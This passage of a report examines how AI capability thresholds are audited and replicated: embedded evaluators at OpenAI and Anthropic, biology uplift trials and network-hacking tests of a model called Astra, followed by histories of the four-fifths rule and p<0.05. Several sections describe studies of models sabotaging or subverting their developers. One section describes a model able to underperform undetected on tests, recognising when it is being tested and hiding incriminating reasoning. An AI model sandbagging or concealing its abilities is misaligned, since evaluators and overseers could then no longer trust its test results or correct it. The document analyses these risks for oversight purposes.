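| METR at OpenAI, August | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident | Any non-public information | Indirect |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees can see | Narrow redactions, with no veto | Direct for AI research |
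| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers | Confidential information | Indirect |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | Indirect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Confidential information | Indirect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Confidential information | Little |
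| Anthropic's external reviewers | A nearly unredacted Risk Report | Confidential information | Direct |

#### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a November METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its model development, which prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to automating that work. Anthropic's AI research threshold concerns this quantity. Anthropic had last revised the threshold in July, so the report could inform the next revision but did not cause any earlier one.

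Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review its Risk Reports. This comes closest to a threshold review because Anthropic must state in the reports whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. The reviewers judge the reasoning, state where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic selects them in consultation with its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the people who conduct the review must have no close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

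The arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that if the AI research threshold is too high, Anthropic may never have to bring in the reviewers who could point this out. It must hold a full review only if a report covers a model over that threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, although the Trust can also ask for one. The second is that reviewers get the report late. They receive it within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board sees the report and may later require this.

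#### Inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluator organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run.

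Critics told NPR that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

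Von Arx's complaint matters for thresholds because employees can tell an auditor what to look for. In May, a few people at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board, and an outsider limited to approved contacts and documents might never have met those employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of organisations and considered the work valuable, but agreed that the access did not meet Altman's commitment.

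None of the four is responsible for deciding whether the High or Critical threshold is in the right place, but their results could still help. For example, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception, OpenAI would have less reason to trust a low score on its other tests, though someone at OpenAI would have to make that connection.

### Redaction, payment and publication

For its August investigation, METR agreed that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning verbatim, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures. METR stated that, except where it said so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust an account they cannot check. Anthropic's external reviewers must likewise say whether the redactions in a Risk Report affect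 their disagreements with it.

Apollo Research has secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

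*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a threshold is too high, since nobody can exploit that finding and the public may be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

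Payment is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. It also calls for waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and for disclosure of financial ties. METR took no fee for its August work, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

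Even an unpaid auditor depends on the company for access. To its credit, METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. This admission is the best evidence that invited audits have a limit that better contracts won't remove.

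The company also decides what an auditor can examine. The Decoder reported that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident should establish what happened, trace the root causes and judge whether the planned remedies would work, and that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI first offered METR two days on its premises and later extended this to six. It excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the review, so METR could not say whether OpenAI had drawn the right lessons for its safeguards or thresholds.

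### Audit duties in law

Laws can allow outside scrutiny of a model without the developer's invitation. California's SB 53 does so only in part. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to hire an auditor. CIO Dive reported that a bill awaiting the Illinois governor's signature would introduce third-party audits of model safety. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints.

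The European power is the most useful of these for testing a threshold. The Commission can use it to investigate systemic risks as well as to check compliance, and can also amend the compute threshold in response to what it finds. However, its evaluation unit is small and will have to choose carefully which models to examine.

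## Independent replication of threshold measurements

Even an auditor inside a company works largely from evidence that the company produced. Replication is a more demanding check because people independent of the original testers repeat the measurement or judgement. Few outsiders have yet done this for the results that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and their attempts show that two careful teams can easily get different answers.

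### Four kinds of replication

People use the word "replication" for four different activities, and only some of them can show that a threshold is in the wrong place.

| Kind of replication | What it can correct | Bearing on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating from the same data | Slips in arithmetic and analysis | None, since it corrects only the model's score |
| Rerunning the same test | Luck, and one team's choice of settings | None, since it corrects only the model's score |
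| Testing the same capability by another method | A test that measures the wrong thing | Can show that the cut-off score is too high or too low |
| Asking other experts to make the same determination | One group's reading of mixed evidence | Can expose a badly worded or badly placed threshold, if the experts are free to question it |

A company might treat a score of 60 on a test as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. If its new model scores 57, recalculating the score or rerunning the test may show that it should have been 62. Neither check can show whether danger begins at 60, because both take the test and its cut-off for granted. If a different kind of test shows that models scoring 45 on the first test already have the dangerous capability, the company should lower the cut-off.

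Recalculation takes the least work of the four and can be done in a few minutes. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without succeeded. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt. The paper gives the totals after two attempts as four of five with AI and three of five without, but the second total should be two of five. Unless one of the earlier counts is wrong, AI's advantage after two attempts was two people instead of one. The pilot was too small for this to change its conclusions, but a company could easily make the same mistake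 in a trial that determines whether it releases a model.

### How often two teams will disagree

In measurement science, repeatability refers to the variation one team finds when it reruns a test under the same conditions, while reproducibility refers to the variation between teams that use their own staff, tools and settings. If one team gets scores of 61, 62 and 61 for a model and another gets 54, 55 and 54, each team's results are repeatable, but at least one team's results are wrong.

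Take a threshold of 60 and a model whose true score is 57. Different teams' readings scatter around the true score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is then (60 − 57)/5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the true score, so each team has a 27 per cent chance of reading 60 or more. Two teams disagree when one reads 60 or more and the other does not, which happens with probability

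2 × 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40 per cent of the time. Neither team need have made a mistake. If the model's true score were 45, they would disagree less than once in 300 attempts. A disagreement about a model far from the threshold is therefore good evidence that somebody has made an error, but a disagreement about a model close to it is only to be expected.

Averaging results from more teams reduces the chance of a false alarm, but slowly, because the standard deviation of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of teams. It takes eight teams to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and nobody has arranged eight independent tests of a frontier model's most dangerous abilities.

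### The joint testing exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI safety institutes and similar offices, has come closest to such an arrangement. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025) describes one of its joint exercises, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger exercise on AI agents, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. That exercise was meant more to learn how to test agents than to measure how well the models scored.

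For the part on hacking, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly available models on two sets of puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). The testers agreed on a common baseline, with ten attempts at each task and the same tools and limits. Each then changed one setting at a time to see how the scores changed.

The choice of puzzles affected scores most. One model solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks. Doubling the amount of text a model could process had almost no effect. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, led one model to try more than twice as many distinct actions but reduced its average Intercode score by 39 per cent. New instructions lowered the same model's Intercode score from 67.5 to 62 per cent, although the main statistical analysis found no significant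 effect from instructions overall. If the cut-off had been 65 per cent, that change alone would have moved the model below it.

On about half the Intercode tasks (49 per cent for one model and 57 per cent for the other), the same model under the same settings succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A single attempt at each task would have given a misleading picture of which tasks the model could do. Uncertainty about the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which can help testers decide how many attempts to run.

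Grading was another source of variation. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI models graded the agents' behaviour and people then checked the grades. For tasks in Farsi, the automated graders disagreed with the Canadian team's human annotators in 22 and 27 per cent of cases. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), which later ran a joint test of data leaks by agents, attributed such inconsistencies to differing opinions about a task and its context. Adding more test questions would not remove such disagreements.

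The exercise is weaker evidence about reproducibility than its size suggests. The testers deliberately shared a baseline and some of their code, which removed many of the differences that separate independent teams. That was the right way to isolate the effect of each setting, but it does not show how much two teams' results would differ if each built its own test. Both models in the hacking tests were openly available, whereas threshold decisions mostly concern closed frontier models. Seah and colleagues' report is also inconsistent, as its detailed results show that "Model E" was the one sensitive to temperature but its summary of key findings names "Model F".

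### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known retest of a company's own score was of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's test had 290. With those numbers, the standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, which combine to 3.7, so the gap is about four standard errors. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better tools, and that the difference in problems might also matter. The public o3 also differed somewhat from the model OpenAI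 had tested in December.

The two scores could differ without any dishonesty. But if the threshold for extra safeguards had been 20 per cent, o3 would have exceeded it on OpenAI's test and fallen below it on the independent one. People usually worry that a company will understate a dangerous ability, but here the independent test produced the lower score. If the difference comes from elicitation, the higher score is closer to what the model can do, so a regulator should not simply average the two.

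Always taking the higher score also makes an overestimate more likely. In the example with a true score of 57, the higher of two readings reaches 60 about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for one reading. A regulator should first find out why the scores differ, which requires both teams to publish their settings.

### Can AI help novices in a laboratory?

Testing the same capability by another method is more informative about a threshold, and the best examples come from biology. OpenAI has said that laboratory studies could change its precautionary rating of Astra as High for biology. The largest published study of this kind is a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave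 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone, some with AI and some without, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

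The trial was too small to show that AI was no help, although this result, taken by itself, suggests it. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI did double the odds, there would be a 46 per cent chance (2 × 0.36 × 0.64) that one of two such trials would find a significant effect and the other would not.

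Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the task results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The British government's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

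| Test | What participants did | Success with AI, relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | Completed three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | Completed a typical laboratory task | 1.4 times |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Made bacteria produce a protein at the first attempt | 3 times, with five people in each group |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Planned how to acquire a weapon | 2.53 times |
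| Zhang | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times |
| AI Security Institute | Wrote a procedure for recreating a virus | Almost 5 times |

In its 2025 planning trial, Anthropic considered risk acceptable if Claude improved people's plans by a factor of 2.8 or less. Zhang's estimate is well above that figure, while Hong and colleagues' entire interval for a typical task is below it. The figure applies to Anthropic's own trial, so neither result shows that a model crossed Anthropic's threshold, but the contrast shows how much a cut-off depends on the test it was set for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, calls it mixed and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. If so, a company could act too early by relying on written tests or too late by waiting for laboratory proof.

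A good trial also needs a task that few people can do without AI and that some could do with it. The core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial were so hard that hardly anyone finished them, whereas Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy to separate the groups, partly because staff helped people who got stuck. Experts are poor at guessing which tasks are suitable. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the Active Site trial. The forecasts were 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it, roughly two and five times the actual rates.

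The surprising result is the part of the trial most relevant to thresholds. One of the organisers wrote in an account published by METR (2026) that several people had revised their estimates of the risk somewhat downwards. If novices fail for lack of practical skill, a threat model based on their access to knowledge places the danger too early. However, the trial doesn't establish how much help would be too much. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this, so even a perfect repeat of their trial could not settle whether a model had reached OpenAI's High threshold.

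The trial was not fully independent of the industry either. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund it and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it, and the organisers registered their main outcome before the trial began. These protections are good, and better than those most companies provide for their own tests.

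### The British tests of Astra

The AI Security Institute published its own tests of Astra on 1 December 2026, after OpenAI had rated the model Critical for hacking. OpenAI's experts had tested the model against a particular browser and operating system. The institute instead used Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists had reviewed the network's security design and nobody had planted a way in, so a model had to find its own route.

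Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that both Astra models could break into a better-protected network without human help, and describes a rapid advance in hacking ability since April.

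If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 are hard to reconcile with a true success rate below about 78 per cent. But the task was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Switching off the safeguards was correct, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without them. The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation, since OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "hardened" targets and many well-protected companies have staff who watch for intruders. The setup error is the most troublesome, because repeated runs reduce the influence of luck but don't remove an error that affects all of them. The 12 runs show excellent repeatability by one team on one network.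 To test reproducibility, another team would have to build a comparable network and see whether it gets a similar result.

Irregular's earlier tests also show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of tests, CyScenarioBench, rose from 27 to 59 per cent. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges labelled "Easy", 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones and 39 per cent of the "Hard" ones. Since Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, the labels do not reliably match what is difficult for an AI model and would be a poor basis for a threshold.

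Three organisations with different methods therefore agree that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Their agreement is strong evidence about the model's ability, but weaker evidence that Critical is the right classification. The institute's results appeared almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they could only confirm the company's decision afterwards.

### Reviews that reached their own conclusion

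Other experts can also repeat a determination without rerunning the tests. METR has done this for Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, in which the company assesses whether one of its models might covertly work against it and contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, though it doubted some of the arguments and evidence. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, again with reservations about Anthropic's reasoning.

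A review that accepts a conclusion but disputes the reasons for it is more useful than a simple endorsement. If Anthropic later relies on one of the disputed arguments for a more capable model, readers will know that the argument was already weak. METR's separate review of Anthropic's assessment of automated research also accepted the company's conclusion, but largely on other evidence.

These reviews are still less independent than a fresh determination. METR started from Anthropic's written case, and people who read a confident conclusion first tend to reach a similar one. The reviews would be more independent if reviewers saw the evidence and wrote down their own estimate of the risk before reading the company's. If several reviewers did this separately, the spread of their estimates would also give the first real measure of how reproducible this kind of judgement is. For a threshold that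 depends on words such as "significantly", the spread might be larger than any error in the test scores.

### When agreement is misleading

Two teams may agree only because they share a mistake. Seah and colleagues describe an Intercode task whose instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every team that used the same task would have lost points in the same way. In all, possible faults in the test environment affected 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. These faults may have made both models look weaker than they were, though a stronger model might have worked around them.

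More teams would not have helped. Suppose that a dangerous model's true score is 62, but a fault in a shared test takes 5 points off every reading, so the readings centre on 57. If eight teams use this test, there is about a 95 per cent chance that their average will fall below the threshold of 60 and they will clear the model. A single team using a test without the fault would have a 66 per cent chance of catching the model. Adding one team with a different test can therefore help more than adding seven with the same test.

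A model that recognises a test could cause a more worrying shared error. The Singaporean team in the joint exercise saw signs of "simulation awareness" in some of the agents' answers. Astra can underperform undetected when told to, and OpenAI says it is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If a model hid its abilities without being told to, independent teams might all record the same low score, and their agreement would make a false result look reliable.

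### What stops others from repeating a test

Rerunning a measurement requires the same model, and models do not stay available for long. During the Active Site trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the companies released them. Repeating the trial exactly would require every model the participants used in the summer of 2025, without its usual filters, introduced in the same order. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can check only the records that the original testers kept.

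Access is unequal even while a model is on sale. The British institute could test Astra without its safeguards, but the model would refuse many of the same tasks for an ordinary customer. Money is a smaller obstacle for hacking tests. Thesis9 estimated that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost about $50 in computing. A university could afford hundreds of such runs if it had the network and a version of the model without safeguards.

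Laboratory trials are much more expensive. According to the METR account, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and a team of four worked on it for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The organiser proposes that separate teams run such trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This would work only if companies could tighten safeguards after a bad result, so it would not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

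Unequal elicitation is harder to fix with money. In the Active Site trial, some participants hardly used the AI models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to one. Zhang reports that AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them. A later trial with better-trained volunteers might therefore find more benefit from the same models. That would be a sound reason to revise the estimate of danger, but anyone who compared only the headline numbers would see a failed replication.

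### Secret tests and outside checks

Some secrecy is necessary. Once questions are public, they can end up in training data, and the next model may score well because it has memorized the answers. OpenAI had to build a new hacking test for Astra partly for this reason. Publishing questions about weapons could also help the people whom the thresholds are meant to stop.

But keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. The wrong file name in Intercode was found because outsiders could read the task and the models' attempts at it. In a private test, only the company could have looked, and a company has little reason to investigate a low score that lets it release a model. FrontierMath's problems were also private, but OpenAI had funded their creation and had access to most of them, which made OpenAI's early score harder for outsiders to trust.

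Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to share sensitive evidence without publishing it, such as letting a few members of an audit team examine it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible. For a dangerous-capability test, that would mean giving at least one outside team the questions and the model without its safeguards, so the team could rerun the test. A government institute is a natural choice because it has no model to sell, although a government may have reasons for keeping the results of hacking tests secret.

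Most of the information another scientist needs to repeat a measurement is safe to publish. A company can report the number of questions, the settings, the number of attempts, the share of failures caused by faulty equipment, and the cut-off it chose in advance, all without revealing a single question. Hong and colleagues also published their tasks and standards for success, which they could do because they had used a harmless virus. Testers who choose a safe stand-in at the start avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and checking, but the stand-in may not represent the real danger well.

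Secrecy also becomes less useful when a company retires a test. OpenAI built its newer hacking test from flaws that were already public, so other researchers could build something similar now. Questions about weapons may stay dangerous for decades, but a company could safely publish a retired hacking test once software makers have fixed the flaws it uses. Outsiders could then check the determinations that were based on it, though usually too late to affect the model's release.

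## How thresholds become fixed without evidence

Independent tests can show that a threshold is in the wrong place, but someone still has to act on the results. In older fields of regulation and research, people have kept provisional figures for decades, sometimes long after there was good evidence against them. This can happen without anyone planning it, through ordinary habits that each leave traces an outsider can look for.

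### How a number sets

One such habit is copying. A legislator who needs a figure cites one from an earlier law, and the next legislator finds two laws with the same figure and takes the agreement as support. An investigator can detect this by tracing the citations back. If they all end at one document that gives no reason for the figure, the later laws add no evidence for it. Using the figure for a purpose it was not chosen for is also a bad sign.

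Companies then write software, train staff and sign contracts that assume the threshold. Having paid for all this, they have a reason to defend a rule they may have opposed at first. One sign of this is a company that resists either raising or lowering the threshold. Another is a product that has the figure built in as a default.

Amending a threshold also costs more than keeping it. Suppose a revision costs 10 units in consultation, legal work and new equipment, and a better figure is worth 4 units a year. If the new figure stays right for five years, the revision brings in 20 units and is worth making. If the technology changes so fast that the figure is out of date after two years, the revision brings in only 8 units, less than it cost. Officials may therefore have the least reason to make any single revision in the fields where thresholds go out of date fastest, at least until the error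 grows large. These costs are discouraging revision if officials acknowledge that a figure is wrong but leave it alone, or repeatedly miss their own deadlines for reviewing it.

Developers, meanwhile, learn to aim just below the threshold. If a threshold has no effect on behaviour, about as many cases should fall just below it as just above. If an inspector finds 90 just below and 50 just above, chance is a poor explanation, because those counts are 3.4 standard deviations from an even split. Aiming also makes the measurement less useful, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed on average that the law applied to AI thresholds, with a mean score of 1.20 on a scale from −2 to 2.

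The most damaging habit is treating a pass as proof of safety. Unless someone examines the cases that pass, nobody will collect the evidence that could show the threshold is too lenient. An investigator can check for this by comparing how much testing is done on passing and failing cases.

### The four-fifths rule

An American employer can break the law without meaning to if its hiring test screens out one group disproportionately and it cannot show that the job requires the test. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Under the four-fifths rule, a quick check for disparate impact, federal agencies generally see evidence of it when one racial, ethnic or sex group is hired at less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 90 per cent of white applicants and 67 per cent of Black applicants fails the check, because the ratio is 74 per cent.

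Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to Californian guidance of 1972 and found no official reason for the figure. They quote an account in Dan Biddle's 2006 handbook that attributes the rule to two compromises. The drafters wanted a proper statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not run one. They also had to settle between those who wanted 70 per cent and those who wanted 90.

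A 1974 federal memo used the figure as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and in 1978 the main enforcement agencies put it into their Uniform Guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. The agencies called the figure a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition".

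They also warned against applying it rigidly. With few applicants, chance alone can cause a failure. If an employer gives ten men and ten women the same 25 per cent chance of a job, one sex's hiring rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 78 per cent of the time. The rule also treats selective employers more harshly. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares a firm that hires 2 per cent of white and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 per cent. The first fails and the second passes, although the second rejects Black applicants at 2.7 times the rate of white ones.

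The courts mostly heeded the warning. The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that the figure had been only a rule of thumb for judges, and appeals courts have declined to treat it as the legal test. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), an appeals court found enough evidence to require the city to justify a police drug test that nearly everyone of either race had passed.

Employers had more reason to take the figure literally. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to show that the test predicted job performance. Showing this requires technical and expensive studies, so employers had a strong incentive to clear the 80 per cent line.

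Raghavan and Kim report that makers of hiring software now run statistical checks on a new model. If the checks show a large gap between groups, they remove the data that contribute to it, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to be fair, but it also makes a lawsuit harder to start. A developer can even pick a cut-off score at which two groups pass at similar rates while the ranking still favours one of them, which matters if the employer interviews people in order of rank.

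#### From guideline to software

In the original version of their paper, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) reconstructed how computer scientists turned the guideline into a formula. They focused on Feldman and colleagues' 2015 definition, under which a dataset has "disparate impact" if the minority's rate of good outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. Turning the guideline into this definition requires several changes.

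| The 1978 guideline | The software metric | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies generally treat a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is disparate impact | Removes the employer's chance to justify the test |
| Hiring and other employment decisions | Any decision with a good and a bad outcome | Extends the figure to loans, bail and medicine |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group | Any attribute with two values | Merges groups that may fare very differently |
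| Comparison with the most successful group | Comparison with the majority | Hides a majority that does badly |

The last change can reverse the result. Suppose most applicants are women, and an employer hires 20 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. Under the guideline, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, and the employer fails. The software definition puts the majority group, here women, in the denominator, so the ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, and the employer passes.

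Watkins and colleagues then found that six of seven software packages for testing fairness suggested an 80 per cent threshold. Audit-AI's makers called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it has never been. Aequitas applied the same threshold to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags people from each group. IBM's package used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Microsoft deliberately left any threshold out of its package, Fairlearn, but one data scientist who found no figure there took 80 per cent from IBM's instead.

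The paper's total of at least 600,000 downloads overstates how widely the 80 per cent threshold spread, because more than half were of Fairlearn, which did not suggest it. The three freely available packages that did had about 284,000 downloads by February 2022, and some of the people who downloaded them surely never used the figure. Watkins and Chen also acknowledge that it is hard to show that the 2015 definition caused the later ones, and that Feldman and colleagues had presented their choice of 0.8 as a notational convenience. Still, a programmer who calls a rule of thumb a legal requirement must have got the idea from somewhere other than the Guidelines.

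The federal rule may now disappear for reasons largely unrelated to evidence about the 80 per cent threshold. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its own guidelines, and according to the National Law Review, the agency planned final action for November. The constitutional objection is to disparate-impact liability itself and would apply equally to a rule of 70 or 90 per cent. Repealing the Guidelines would also leave software defaults unchanged.

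### The p < 0.05 convention

Scientists have argued more openly about a similar threshold. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.

The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 5% significance level in his 1925 textbook. He noted that a probability of 1 in 20 corresponds to a deviation of 1.96, or nearly 2, standard deviations, and called this a convenient cutoff. He also printed tables that made the level easy to use. A year later he wrote that people who wanted stricter odds could use 1 in 50 or 1 in 100. In 1956, when many researchers were close to applying one fixed level in all circumstances, he denied that any scientist did so.

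In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, and calling results between the two "suggestive". They calculated that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, favouring a real effect over none by a factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4 under reasonable assumptions.

Suppose researchers test 1,100 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect a true effect 80 per cent of the time at a significance threshold of 0.05. They will find 80 true effects and 50 false ones (5 per cent of the 1,000 false ideas), so 38 per cent of their discoveries will be wrong. At 0.005 they will find only 5 false ones. If they also make their studies about 70 per cent larger, they will still find 80 true effects, and only 6 per cent of their discoveries will be wrong. With studies of the original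 size, they will find only about 50 true effects.

Benjamin and colleagues also cited replications of published experiments. In psychology, about half of the original results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with about a quarter of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85 and 44 per cent. This shows that many results that meet the 0.05 threshold are weak, but it does not favour 0.005 over other cutoffs, since stronger results should replicate more often whatever the cutoff.

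Daniël Lakens and 87 colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that no single significance level suits every study. They wanted researchers to choose a level before collecting data, explain the choice, and stop using the phrase "statistically significant". They objected because the right level depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which is also the basis of the formula for when a developer should add safeguards. A laboratory screening cheap compounds for further study can tolerate far more false alarms than a regulator approving a drug. They also feared that larger studies would leave less money for repeating old ones.

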